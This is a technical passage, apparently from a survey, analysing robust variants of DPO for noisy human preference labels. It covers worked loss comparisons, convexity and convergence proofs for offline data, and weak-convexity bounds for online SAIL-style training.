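The sum of the scores is the same for every ranking. Suppose that a response with score a stands directly above one with a lower score b, in positions t and t + 1, and let T be the sum of exp(g) over the scores g of all responses below them. Swapping the two changes only the sum that starts at position t + 1, from exp(b) + T to exp(a) + T. Sums that start at position t or earlier contain both responses in either order, and sums that start below position t + 1 contain neither. Because a is larger than b, the changed sum grows and the loss rises.

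From any ranking, we can repeat such swaps as long as a higher score is directly above a lower one. Each swap raises the loss and leaves one fewer pair in descending order, so the process must end, and it can end only in ascending order. Ascending order therefore gives the highest possible loss. Swapping equal scores doesn't change the loss, so the result also holds when there are ties.

If three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0 are recorded in that order, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the top two gives the order 1, 2, 0 and a loss of 1.53. Swapping the bottom two then gives 1, 0, 2 and a loss of 3.53, and swapping the top two again gives 0, 1, 2 and a loss of 3.72. The other two orders, 2, 0, 1 and 0, 2, 1, have losses of 1.72 and 2.72. With ρ = 0.2, the robust loss is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 3.72 = 1.32.

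The three pairs have margins of 1, 1 and 2, so penalising each pair separately by 0.2 times its margin would add 0.8 to the loss, while the ranking adversary adds 0.6. Wu and colleagues stress that for three or more responses their correction does not reduce to a collection of pairwise corrections.

Chowdhury and colleagues also give a debiased loss for rankings. They assume that the recorded ranking is wrong with probability ε and that every wrong ranking is equally likely. Their loss gives the recorded ranking extra weight and subtracts a share of every other ranking's loss, so sorting doesn't help compute it. In the example with ε = 0.2, debiasing lowers the recorded ranking's loss from 0.72 to 0.21.

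For two responses, the worst ranking puts the higher-scored response last. With m again the margin in favour of the recorded winner, the larger of L(m) and L(−m) is L(m) + max(0, m), and Wu and colleagues' loss becomes

L(m) + ρ max(0, m).

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, also derive a margin penalty, from a Wasserstein distance that increases when a label is flipped. They add two more adversaries, each with its own radius. One perturbs the numerical representation of the prompt, and the other reweights groups of users.

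When ε = ρ, cDPO, the ball and the band have the same loss, L(m) + ρm, on any label that the model agrees with. They differ only on labels that the model contradicts, where m is negative. There, cDPO weakens the label's pull by ρ, the ball leaves it unchanged, and the band strengthens it by ρ. This difference matters because, on a noisy comparison, the model will contradict some of the labels whichever response it favours.

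### One comparison under five losses

We return to the earlier comparison, in which flips at ε = 0.2 reduce a 90% preference for the first response to an observed 74%, and set ρ to 0.2 as well. We assume that labels are plentiful and that this comparison's margin can be set freely. In a log-linear policy, the margins share weights, so the fit to one comparison would have to be traded off against the fit to the others.

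If m is the margin in favour of the first response, the slope of the average DPO loss is σ(m) − Q, so DPO stops where the model's probability σ(m) equals Q, the observed 74%. Each correction adds a term to this slope, which moves the stopping point. cDPO adds ε(2Q − 1), or 0.096, so the model stops at 0.740 − 0.096 = 0.644. rDPO adds −0.160. While the margin is positive, the ball adds ρQ = 0.148 and the band adds ρ = 0.200.

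The last two columns of the table show each trained model's average clean loss if the clean preference is 90% and if it is 54%, the lowest value in the band.

| Loss | Correction for each label | Model's probability | Margin | Clean loss at 90% | Clean loss at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | Q = 0.740 | 1.05 | 0.406 | 0.782 |
| rDPO | −εm / (1 − 2ε) | (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = 0.900 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 1.116 |
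| cDPO | εm | ε + (1 − 2ε)Q = 0.644 | 0.59 | 0.499 | 0.713 |
| Ball | ρ max(0, m) | (1 − ρ)Q = 0.592 | 0.37 | 0.561 | 0.695 |
| Band | ρ abs(m) | Q − ρ = 0.540 | 0.16 | 0.632 | 0.690 |

For scale, the reference policy has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693 in both columns.

These margins can correspond to very different behaviour. Because m includes the factor β, a policy with margin m multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response against the second by exp(m/β). At β = 0.1, the value in Li and colleagues' experiment, this multiplier is 5 for the band, about 35,000 for DPO and about 3.5 billion for rDPO.

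Under the flip model, debiasing sharpens the observed preference because label flips have pulled it toward an even split. In this example, flips have reduced its distance from an even split to 0.24, down from 0.40. rDPO divides by 1 − 2ε, or 0.6, and recovers 0.40. cDPO treats the observed preferences as clean and applies the noise to them, so it multiplies by 0.6 a second time and ends at 0.144.

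Worst-case training flattens for another reason. The adversary always shifts the labels against the response the model favors, and a smaller margin limits how much that shift can raise the loss. Whatever label probability the adversary chooses, the model minimizes its loss by matching it, and the remaining loss is greatest at 50%, where the label is hardest to predict. (The loss is convex in the margin and linear in the probability, so the answer is the same whichever side moves first.) The adversary therefore chooses the probability in its set closest to 50%, and the model matches it. The ball runs from 59.2% to 79.2% and the band from 54% to 94%, so the trained model's probability is 59.2% for the ball and 54% for the band.

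A set that contains the clean preference can therefore give a less accurate model than one that doesn't. The band contains the clean preference of 90% and the ball doesn't, yet the model trained on the ball ends closer to 90%. The band's advantage is that it keeps its model's clean loss at or below 0.690 for any clean preference from 54% to 94%, while rDPO's could be as high as 1.116. Whether this bound is worth having depends on where in that range the clean preference is likely to be, because rDPO has the lower clean loss whenever people prefer the first response more than about 75% of the time.

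### Comparisons that the worst-case losses flatten completely

If the band includes 50%, the adversary can make the comparison an even split, and the best margin is zero. The slope of the band loss is 1/2 − Q + ρ just to the right of m = 0 and 1/2 − Q − ρ just to the left. When Q is within ρ of one half, the right slope is zero or positive and the left slope is zero or negative, so the minimum is at m = 0.

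With ρ = 0.2, the model learns nothing about which response is better from any comparison with an observed share between 30% and 70%. The best margin is zero at an observed 69%, just as it is at 50%, regardless of the number of labels. These comparisons still affect training, because the penalty pulls their margins back towards zero if training on other comparisons moves them away from it.

The band loss discards more information than it appears to, because flips have already moved the observed shares towards the middle. At ε = 0.2, an observed 70% corresponds to a clean 83%, or odds of five to one. If a developer sets ρ equal to the flip rate, which is enough to guarantee that the band covers random flips, the band loss therefore discards the direction of every preference weaker than five to one.

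The ball discards fewer comparisons, because its best margin is zero only if neither (1 − ρ)Q nor (1 − ρ)(1 − Q) is above one half. At ρ = 0.2, this covers observed shares from 37.5% to 62.5%. Kim and colleagues' band with ρ = 0.2 discards nearly the same comparisons as Li and colleagues', those with observed shares from about 30% to 70%, but it shrinks lopsided preferences less. It would train an observed 95% to 85%, whereas a fixed band of 0.2 would train it to 75% if Li and colleagues' limit on ρ allowed a band that wide. cDPO never discards a comparison, because multiplying a preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε cannot make it zero.

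### Which assumption favours which loss

rDPO is the right choice if flips are random, equally likely for both responses and equally common everywhere, and if the developer knows their rate. Chowdhury and colleagues can then bound the distance between the trained policy and the clean one. The rate is a delicate thing to get wrong. With an observed 74%, a developer who assumes 0.25 instead of 0.2 raises the target from 90% to 98% and the margin from 2.20 to 3.89. At 0.26 the target is 100% and no finite margin reaches it.

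The band is useful when annotators are biased. In the earlier example, length bias lowered the shorter answer's share from 55% to 44%. DPO therefore learns to favour the longer answer, and rDPO with ε = 0.2 favours it more strongly because it adjusts the 44% down to 40%. With ρ = 0.2, the band leaves the margin at zero, which avoids learning the wrong preference but doesn't recover the correct preference for the shorter answer.

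More generally, the band loss gives the first response a positive margin only if every probability in the band is above one half. If the band contains the clean preference, that preference is also above one half, so a freely chosen margin never favours the response that people like less. The same reasoning applies to the ball if it contains the clean preference. I think this is the strongest argument for worst-case training on a single comparison. It requires knowing only how large the errors can be, not how they arose.

 

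The ball is better suited to near-ties. If such a pair has a single label, the ball with ρ = 0.2 stops the margin at 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO lets it grow without limit. cDPO stops the margin at the same point and is simpler to compute. For pairs with one label each, the choice between the two therefore matters only where the model ends up contradicting the label.

None of the five losses protects against a targeted attack. If an attacker reverses a 90% preference, the observed share is 10%, and DPO fits that 10%. rDPO with ε = 0.05 fits a more extreme 5.6%. The band would need a radius of 0.4 to bring the margin to zero, but Li and colleagues' theorem requires a radius below 0.1 for that comparison.

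## Fixed datasets: convexity and reaching the global optimum

Wu and colleagues' robust loss has a closed form, which makes it easy to compute. With a fixed dataset and a log-linear policy, the loss is also convex in the weights, so every stationary point is a global minimum and training cannot settle at a poor solution. Their offline theorem bounds the number of steps a simple algorithm needs to get close to a global minimum.

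### Why the robust loss is convex

With a log-linear policy, we can treat each score in the ranking loss as affine in the weights θ, because the non-affine part cancels.

The Plackett-Luce loss is minus the sum of the K scores, plus log S₁ + … + log S_K, where each S is a sum of exponentials of scores. The first part is affine and therefore convex. If θ moves along a straight line at constant speed, each score gⱼ changes at a constant rate cⱼ. The first derivative of log Σ exp(gⱼ) along the line is the average of the rates cⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(gⱼ), and the second derivative is the variance of the rates under the same weights. A variance is never negative, so each logarithm is convex along every line, and the loss of any given ranking, as a sum of convex functions, is convex in θ.

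The robust loss is 1 − ρ times the recorded ranking's loss plus ρ times the largest of the K! ranking losses, which the adversary adds. Each ranking loss is convex in the weights, so at any point between two settings of the weights, it is at or below the straight line between its values at those settings. This holds for the ranking with the largest loss at that point, and its value at each setting is at most the maximum there, so the maximum is also convex. Both coefficients, 1 − ρ and ρ, are nonnegative, so the robust loss is convex, and so is its average over the dataset.

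The proof depends on grouping the terms this way because, if we write the robust loss as the nominal loss plus a correction, the correction need not be convex once there are three responses. Suppose the first two responses have scores 2 and 0, the third has a negative score g, and the label ranks them in that order. The correction then varies with g as ρ times −g − log(1 + exp(g)), which is concave. The total is still convex because the nominal loss contains log(1 + exp(g)) with a weight of 1, which is at least ρ. By contrast, Chowdhury and colleagues' debiased ranking loss can be nonconvex on a single record because it subtracts multiples of other rankings' losses, although its average over the label errors is the clean loss, which is convex.

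With a neural network the scores are no longer affine in the weights, and the argument fails at its first step.

### The convergence theorem

Wu and colleagues analyse the projected stochastic subgradient method. At each step, the algorithm draws a record or a small batch at random, computes a subgradient gₜ of the robust loss on that sample, and changes the weights by −ηgₜ, where η is the step size. If the weights leave a permitted ball, the algorithm moves them to the nearest point in it. After T steps, it returns the average of the weights it has visited.

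The theorem assumes a log-linear policy whose weight vector has length at most W and whose feature vectors have length at most F. The records must not depend on θ. The subgradient must be correct on average, and its average squared length must be at most G². If J is the robust objective, θ̄ the averaged weights and θ* a minimiser, then with η = 2W / (G√T)

E[J(θ̄)] − J(θ*) ≤ 2WG / √T.

With β = 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, the gradient at each of the K stages of a ranking is a weighted average of the features of the responses still available, minus the features of the chosen response. Its length is at most 2F, so G = 2KF is enough. Their statement adds a sampling-variance term to G², which is unnecessary because their lemma bounds the subgradient of every record by 2KF, and the average over a batch cannot exceed that bound.

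The proof tracks the squared distance from the current weights θₜ to θ*. Moving a point to the nearest point of a ball never takes it further from anything inside the ball, so

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ · (θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

On average gₜ is a subgradient of J, and convexity makes the average of gₜ · (θₜ − θ*) at least J(θₜ) − J(θ*). After rearranging, 2η times the expected gap at step t is at most the expected fall in squared distance plus η²G². When we add up all T steps, the falls in distance cancel except for the first and last terms, and they total at most (2W)² because both points lie in the ball. Dividing by 2ηT gives an average gap of at most

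2W² / (ηT) + ηG² / 2.

The chosen η makes each term equal to WG/√T. By convexity, the loss at the averaged weights is no higher than the average loss across the training steps.

The gap therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and reaching a gap of ε (here an accuracy, not a flip rate) takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. With a fixed batch size, the number of records drawn grows at the same rate. Wu and colleagues note that this is the standard rate for convex functions with corners, and that a faster one would need smoothness or curvature. The corners matter here because, for pairs, the loss has its corner at a margin of zero, where training starts and where the optimum leaves closely contested comparisons.

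### The size of a guaranteed gap

If W and F are both 1, the bound is 4K/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 6,400 steps for pairs and 25,600 for rankings of four. At the reference policy, every ranking has the same loss, so the robust loss equals the nominal loss at any radius. This untrained loss is log 2 (0.69) for pairs and log 24 (3.18) for rankings of four, so a gap of 0.1 is 14% of it for pairs but 3% for rankings of four. To reach a gap of 14% of the untrained loss, rankings of four would need about 1,200 steps, compared with 6,400 for pairs.

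Comparing the guaranteed gap with 0.69 still makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the robust loss cannot fall to zero. With ρ = 0.2, its lowest possible value on a pair is 0.50, so the untrained policy is at most 0.19 above the optimum. A model guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the optimum may therefore have made only about half of the possible improvement. The bound doesn't rule out zero improvement until about 1,700 steps, and it takes about 170,000 steps to guarantee nine tenths of the improvement. At ρ = 0.5 or more, the untrained policy is optimal for pairs.

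The constants are loose, however. The last stage of a ranking has only one response left, so its gradient is zero and G can be reduced to 2(K − 1)F. This lowers the step counts from 6,400 to 1,600 and from 25,600 to 14,400.

The proof requires only convexity and a bounded subgradient, so it also applies to the other pairwise losses when the data are fixed. The table below uses the sharper constant, with W = F = 1 and the flip rate and radius both set to 0.2. The slope is the rate at which the loss on one label changes with the margin.

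| Loss | Largest slope in the margin | Steps for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.80 | 1,024 |
| DPO | 1.00 | 1,600 |
| Ball | 1.00 | 1,600 |
| Band | 1.20 | 2,304 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 2,845 |

At a flip rate of 0.45, rDPO's slope can reach 5.5 and the count rises to 48,400. Each row measures the gap in a different loss, so cDPO's low count doesn't mean it reaches a good policy fastest.

The number of steps depends on β and W only through their product. Setting β to 0.1 while keeping W at 1 would cut the number of steps a hundredfold. But if the reference weights are zero, it would also confine every margin to between −0.2 and 0.2, a range in which the model can represent only weak preferences.

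### Gradient draws and labels

Wu and colleagues call their count a sample complexity, and it supports two different claims, depending on where the records come from.

Suppose a company collects 6,400 new comparisons and uses each one once. Every step then draws a new record from the population of prompts, responses and observed labels. J is the average robust loss over that population, so the theorem bounds the gap on comparisons the company never collected. Because each step uses one new label, 1/ε² describes how the number of labels grows, as well as the number of steps.

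Now suppose that the algorithm has only 100 comparisons and again takes 6,400 steps, drawing from them at random with replacement, which is equivalent to 64 passes. J is now the average over those 100 comparisons. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 on them but gives no bound for other comparisons. Wu and colleagues' offline algorithm draws its batches from a finite dataset, so J is the average over that dataset unless the algorithm uses each record only once.

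A further argument can connect the two. For pairs with W = F = β = 1, the textbook bound for linear models limits the expected excess population loss of an exact minimiser on n independent records to 4/√n. This limit is 0.04 for 10,000 records but 0.4 for 100, which is more than the untrained policy's largest possible gap at ρ = 0.2. More passes over the data reduce the optimisation error but leave this term unchanged. The bound also requires independence, so ten comparisons of answers to one prompt by one annotator count as fewer than ten independent records.

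Either way, the labels are the observed ones, and how far the robust optimum lies from the clean preferences is a separate matter.

### An adversary who reweights records

Wu and colleagues present their rate as an improvement on the one in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025). That paper also bounds the gap in a robust DPO loss for log-linear policies, but its adversary can change the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Its algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, each needing a batch of n records with n/log n on the order of 1/ε², so the total is about 1/ε⁴ records, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring other constants, an accuracy of 0.1 would take 100 steps of about 650 records each, or 65,000 draws, compared with 100 draws at Wu and colleagues' rate.

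Mandal and colleagues' algorithm needs large batches because its adversary moves probability from records with low losses to records with high ones, and the algorithm finds the worst such reweighting within each batch. With only one record in a batch, there is nothing to reweight, so the method becomes ordinary DPO whatever the radius. Wu and colleagues' adversary instead sorts the responses within one record, so a single record gives a subgradient that is correct on average.

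Using small batches underestimates the adversary's effect in the same way. Suppose half of all records have a loss of 0.2 and half have 1.2, and ρ = 0.1. Over the whole population, the adversary moves a tenth of the probability from the low half to the high half and raises the average loss from 0.7 to 0.8. In batches of two, the adversary can do this only when the batch contains one record of each kind, which happens half the time. The average worst-case loss over such batches is therefore 0.75, an increase of 0.05 instead of 0.1. In batches of ten, only one batch in 512 contains a single kind of record, and the average falls short of 0.8 by about 0.0002.

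In that example the high losses are common. Mandal and colleagues rely on a lemma that bounds the shortfall for every distribution of losses, but its proof wrongly assumes that a root-mean-square is no larger than the mean of absolute values, when it is always at least as large. The bound can fail when high losses are rare. Suppose one record in a million has a loss of 1, the rest have 0, and ρ = 0.2. The population adversary can move a fifth of the probability to the rare record, but a batch of 10,000 contains that record only 1% of the time. The shortfall is about 0.198, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.153.

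The worst case over a total-variation ball equals ρ times the highest possible loss plus 1 − ρ times the average of the worst 1 − ρ share of losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives this formula by duality, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives another proof. Random sampling estimates the second term well, but may take arbitrarily long to find the record with the highest loss. The 1/ε⁴ total therefore also requires assuming that the highest losses are not too rare. This matters for corrupted labels because an isolated wrong label that contradicts a confident model produces a rare, high loss.

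The second part, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), does not need 1/ε⁴ draws even though its adversary also reweights the whole dataset. For the worst share α of the losses, CVaR is the minimum over a number c of

c + (average of max(0, loss − c)) / α.

An algorithm can minimise this over θ and c together, and a single record gives a subgradient that is correct on average. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used a different sampling scheme to improve the dependence on α. Their total is on the order of 1/(αε²), which they proved optimal up to logarithmic factors. For an adversary constrained by the χ² divergence, which measures squared changes in the records' weights, their method needs 1/ε³. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and Ruszczyński (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses*, credit Levy and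 colleagues with 1/ε² for both CVaR and χ², but for χ² that rate applies only when the divergence is a penalty rather than a hard limit.

The 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ rates are for different problems, so comparing them does not show which algorithm is faster. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the source of robustness differs. Their adversary cannot change how common each prompt is, which is the shift Mandal and colleagues mainly want to guard against, and a gap of 0.1 in one robust loss does not correspond to a fixed gap in the other. Mandal and colleagues also did not prove that 1/ε⁴ draws are necessary. Ordinary training is a more useful benchmark. Levy and colleagues note that it already needs 1/ε² gradient evaluations for convex losses, and Wu and colleagues show that guarding against errors in each label separately does not change this rate.

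### From the loss to the weights

The trained weights can be far from the optimal ones even when the gap in loss is small. If both responses in every labelled pair mention the toxin in cooked rice, the weight on that feature cancels out of every margin. The loss is then the same for any value of that weight, but the value still affects how likely the model is to mention the toxin in its own answers.

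Xu and colleagues, who call their Wasserstein and KL versions of robust DPO WDPO and KLDPO, assume that the feature differences between paired responses vary in every direction. The constant λ measures the variation in the direction where it is smallest. Under this assumption, the robust loss is strongly convex, meaning that it rises at least as fast as a fixed multiple of the squared distance from its minimum, so parameters with nearly minimal loss must be close to the minimizer.

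Xu and colleagues use this to bound the distance between two exact minimisers, one for the robust loss on n collected records and one for the robust loss on the population. The two losses differ by an amount of order 1/√n. Strong convexity then limits the squared distance between the minimisers to the same order, so the distance is at most of order n^(−1/4). For ordinary DPO, they obtain a bound of order n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes sixteen times as many labels with WDPO or KLDPO, and four times as many with DPO. For KLDPO, the constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

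The slower rate that Xu and colleagues prove may reflect their proof more than the methods. For ordinary DPO, they can analyse the gradient at the optimum directly. For a worst-case loss, they work from the loss values instead, because taking the gradient and taking the worst case can't be swapped. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

The bound is also very loose at realistic sample sizes. With β = 0.1, weights of length at most 1, λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the WDPO bound on the distance falls below 2 only at about 27 million labels. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative with fewer labels.

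These rates are in terms of the number of labels and assume that the exact minimum has been found, whereas the rates of Wu and colleagues and of Mandal and colleagues are in terms of the number of draws made by a particular algorithm. Adding curvature to Wu and colleagues' theorem would let the gap in loss limit how far the weights are from the optimum, but only loosely. For pairs with β = W = F = 1, reference weights of zero and λ = 0.1, the strong convexity constant is about 0.01. A loss gap of 0.1 then guarantees only that the weights are within 4.4 of the optimum, which is again more than the width of the ball. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 would require a gap of about 0.00005.

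The average gap can also be small when a model makes large errors on one subject. With ρ = 0.2 and labels that all agree, a model that gives the wrong response a margin of 1 has a robust loss of 1.31, compared with 0.50 at the optimum. If the model did this on all 150 food-safety comparisons in a dataset of 10,000 and were optimal on the rest, its average gap would be only 0.012. Even when the gap is zero, the theorem does not bound the clean loss.

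The quality of the text the model writes is even further removed, because the loss contains only the responses in the dataset. In the earlier rice example, training raised the weight on the toxin by 2 and lowered the weight on length by 0.5, so the careful answer A scores 1.5. A ten-word reply that mentions the toxin and explains nothing would score 1.95. Relative to the reference policy, training would raise this reply's probability more than A's, although no annotator had compared it with another response.

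## Data generated by the model: why convexity fails and weak convexity remains

The convexity proof for fixed datasets requires the data to stay the same as the weights change. In online training, the data change too, because the model generates the responses that annotators compare. With a log-linear policy, the loss on each pair is still convex in the weights. But the objective averages these losses over pairs whose probabilities also depend on the weights, and that average may not be convex. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both take the form of this objective from SAIL (self-improving alignment), an earlier method.

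### From two levels to one

The usual online recipe alternates between two steps. Developers fit a reward model to labels on the current responses, then train the policy on that reward and sample new responses from it. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, object that most methods treat the responses in the first step as given, although they come from a policy that depends on the reward. They combine the two steps into a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses a reward function r to minimise

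−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The lower level determines the source of both responses, which is the policy with the highest reward under r after a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

Changing r therefore affects the upper-level loss through both the predicted winner of each pair and the pairs the policy produces. Computing the second effect directly requires differentiating the lower-level solution with respect to r. This means inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

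Ding and colleagues avoid this calculation with the same substitution that produces DPO, which writes the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Choosing a reward function is then equivalent to choosing a policy. With weights θ, the two levels become one:

J(θ) = E[L(m)], with both responses drawn from π_θ.

Here L is the DPO loss and m is the recorded winner's margin. The formula differs from offline DPO only in the source of the responses. The shortcut depends on the exact match between rewards and policies, so it doesn't generally work for two-level problems. Wu and colleagues show that it extends to rankings because Z(x) cancels there too. They then replace the ordinary ranking loss with their robust one, while Li and colleagues add their penalty of ρ|m| to the pairwise loss.

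The "self-improving" in SAIL's name refers to a variant in which the model takes over the labelling after an initial dataset. Neither robustness theorem covers that variant, because both assume that annotators or a fixed reward model keep supplying the labels, and that how they label a given set of responses doesn't depend on θ.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let p(z) be the probability that the model produces a particular prompt and pair of responses z, and let ℓ(z) be the average loss on that pair over its possible labels. Both depend on θ. The objective is the sum of p(z)ℓ(z) over all z, so the product rule gives

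∇J = Σ p(z)∇ℓ(z) + Σ ℓ(z)∇p(z).

Since ∇p = p∇log p, the second sum is also an average over pairs that the model produces:

∇J = E[∇ℓ + ℓS], where S = ∇log π_θ(y₁ | x) + ∇log π_θ(y₂ | x).

The first part is the ordinary DPO gradient. The second is the score-function term, which accounts for the change in the sampled responses. (The formula for this term in *SAIL* has a misprint. The winner's log-probability appears twice and the loser's is missing.) For a log-linear policy, the gradient of log π_θ(y | x) is the feature vector of y minus the average feature vector under the current policy. An algorithm that can compute this average can estimate both parts without bias from a single sampled pair and its label.

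S averages to zero, so the score-function term depends only on differences in loss between pairs. A training step that follows this term makes low-loss pairs more likely and high-loss pairs less likely, regardless of which response won. The term therefore pushes the model towards generating pairs whose outcome the model already predicts well.

An example that Li and colleagues use for another purpose shows how strong this effect can be. It has one prompt and two possible responses, a and b. The only feature is 1 for a and 0 for b, and the reference weight is zero, so the policy generates a with probability σ(θ). If β = 1 and the two samples differ, the margin in favour of a is θ.

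Suppose every annotator prefers a. On a fixed dataset containing both responses, DPO would raise θ without limit. In online training, the two samples are sometimes the same response, in which case the margin is zero and the loss is log 2 (about 0.693), whatever the label.

At θ = 1, the model writes a 73% of the time, and its two samples differ 39% of the time. The ordinary part of the gradient is −0.106 and the score-function term is 0.069, so training still raises θ. At θ = 2, the two parts are −0.025 and 0.091, so training lowers θ. They balance near θ = 1.2, where the model writes a only 77% of the time. Beyond that point, raising θ produces more pairs in which both samples are a, and the loss of 0.693 on these extra pairs outweighs the improvement on the others.

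The score-function term also moves the model away from preferences it already matches. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer a. A model with θ = 1 reproduces that share, so the ordinary part of the gradient is zero. But the score-function term is still positive, and it lowers θ to about 0.8, where the model predicts that a wins 69% of the time. An algorithm that ignores the term would stay at 73%, and according to Ding and colleagues, most online methods ignore it.

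### A penalty that vanishes when the policy is certain

Li and colleagues use the two-response example to show that their robustness penalty is not convex. Leaving out the factor ρβ, the penalty is the average size of the log-ratio margin. It equals |θ| when the samples differ and zero when they are the same, so

R(θ) = 2|θ|σ(θ)σ(−θ).

A convex function's value at θ = 1 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2. Here R(0) is 0 and R(2) is 0.420, so their average is 0.210. R(1) is 0.393, so R is not convex.

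Convexity fails because the margin on a mixed pair grows in proportion to θ, while the probability of producing a mixed pair eventually falls exponentially. The penalty therefore peaks at 0.448 near θ = 1.54 and drops to 0.066 at θ = 5, where the model produces response a 99.3% of the time. As θ tends to infinity, the policy becomes deterministic, so both samples are the same response and the penalty goes to zero.

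On a fixed dataset, a model can avoid this penalty only by giving the recorded responses equal implicit scores. A model that generates its own data can also avoid it by writing the same response every time. The penalty is the same at θ = −5, so always writing the response that people dislike avoids it equally well.

The nominal objective (ρ = 0) is also nonconvex. When everyone prefers a, J is 0.693 at θ = 0, falls to about 0.540 near θ = 1.2, and approaches 0.693 again as θ → ±∞. A bounded convex function on the whole line must be constant, so J is not convex.

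In reinforcement learning, the data also change with the policy, but researchers can sometimes still prove global guarantees. A standard tool is the performance difference lemma, which compares the returns of two policies under the same reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that the lemma doesn't apply to SAIL, because the quantity that serves as the reward also depends on the policy.

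### What weak convexity allows

A function f is κ-weakly convex if f(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖² is convex. If f is twice differentiable, this means that its second derivative in any unit direction is at least −κ, so f can curve downwards, but only to a limited extent.

In optimisation, a function is smooth with constant M if its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. This limits how sharply the function can bend upward or downward. Every such function is M-weakly convex, but a weakly convex function can have corners, where the gradient jumps. The following functions of one variable show the difference.

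| Function | Convex | Smooth | Smallest κ for weak convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| abs(u) | yes | no | 0 |
| sin u | no | yes | 1 |
| abs(u² − 1) | no | no | 2 |
| −abs(u) | no | no | none |

The third function has corners at −1 and 1 and is concave between them. Adding u² turns it into the larger of 2u² − 1 and 1, which is convex. The last function has a corner that points upwards, and no multiple of u² can remove it.

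The robust objectives resemble the third function. Their corners arise because the adversary picks the largest of several losses, and a maximum of smooth functions has only downward-pointing corners. The corners still point downward after multiplying by the probability of a pair, because that probability is positive and smooth in θ. We then only need to bound the downward bending that the changing probabilities introduce.

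### The proof, term by term

Li and colleagues' penalty R is the sum of p times r over all pairs, where r = |h| and h is the log-ratio margin on a pair. Because |h| is not differentiable at zero, the proof replaces it with √(h² + τ²) for a small τ, differentiates, and then lets τ go to zero.

Move θ along a straight line at unit speed, and let primes denote derivatives along the line. Write s for the derivative of log p. Then p′ = ps and p″ = p(s² + s′), and applying the product rule twice gives

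R″ = E[r″ + 2sr′ + s²r + s′r].

Two of these four terms can be negative. To bound them, let B be the greatest length of a feature vector and D the greatest distance the weights may move from the reference weights.

The term r″ is the curvature of the penalty on a fixed pair. It is nonnegative because the margin is affine in θ, so its absolute value is convex. The term s²r is also nonnegative because it is a square times a nonnegative number.

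The cross term 2sr′ is negative when moving along the line increases the margin and makes the pair rarer, or decreases the margin and makes the pair more common. The features of the two responses differ by at most 2B, so |r′| ≤ 2B. Each response's features differ from the policy's average by at most 2B, and a pair has two responses, so |s| ≤ 4B. The cross term is therefore at least −2 × 4B × 2B = −16B².

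The last term is never positive. The second derivative of a response's log-probability is minus the variance of the features along the line, which is at most B². For two responses, s′ is therefore at least −2B². The margin r is at most 2DB, so s′r is at least −4DB³. Adding the two bounds gives the weak-convexity constant for the penalty,

κ_R = 16B² + 4DB³.

In the two-response example, B = 1, and D = 1 if θ must stay between −1 and 1. The next table compares the bounds with the actual values at θ = 1.

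| Term | Possible sign | Lower bound | Value at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r″ | zero or positive | 0 | 0 |
| 2sr′ | either | −16 | −0.363 |
| s²r | zero or positive | 0 | 0.084 |
| s′r | zero or negative | −4 | −0.155 |
| Total | either | −20 | −0.434 |

Most of the negative curvature comes from the cross term. Away from the corner, the curvature of this penalty never falls below about −0.435, so adding 0.22θ² is enough to make it convex. The general bound is much looser, requiring 10θ², because it assumes that every pair has the worst possible values at once.

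### The constant for rankings

Wu and colleagues apply the same four-term formula to their whole robust objective, with the robust ranking loss in place of r. That loss is convex for a fixed list of responses, so its own curvature again poses no problem for weak convexity. It has corners where two rankings tie for the highest loss. The proof smooths these by replacing the maximum over the K! rankings with τ log Σ exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the loss of each ranking and the sum runs over all of them. This raises the maximum by at most τ log K!, which goes to zero as τ does.

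The model now samples K responses, which changes the bounds:

- The derivative s of the list's log-probability is at most 2KB in size, and s′ is at least −KB².
- The derivative of the robust loss is at most 2KB in size.
- The robust loss itself is at most K(log K + 2DB), because each of the K stages contributes at most log K + 2DB.

The cross term is therefore at least −8K²B², and the last term is at least −K²B²(log K + 2DB). Together they give

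κ = K²B²(8 + log K + 2DB).

This constant is a little more than four times as large for lists of four as for pairs. The table sets B = 1 and uses log-ratio scores without the factor β, as Wu and colleagues do in their online analysis.

| Constant | D = 1 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, penalty only, K = 2 | 20 | 36 |
| Wu and colleagues, whole objective, K = 2 | 42.8 | 74.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, whole objective, K = 4 | 182.2 | 310.2 |

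The radius ρ doesn't appear in Wu and colleagues' constant, because the bounds on the robust loss and its derivative hold for every ρ between 0 and 1. Setting ρ = 0 therefore doesn't improve the curvature guarantee, even though it removes the adversary.

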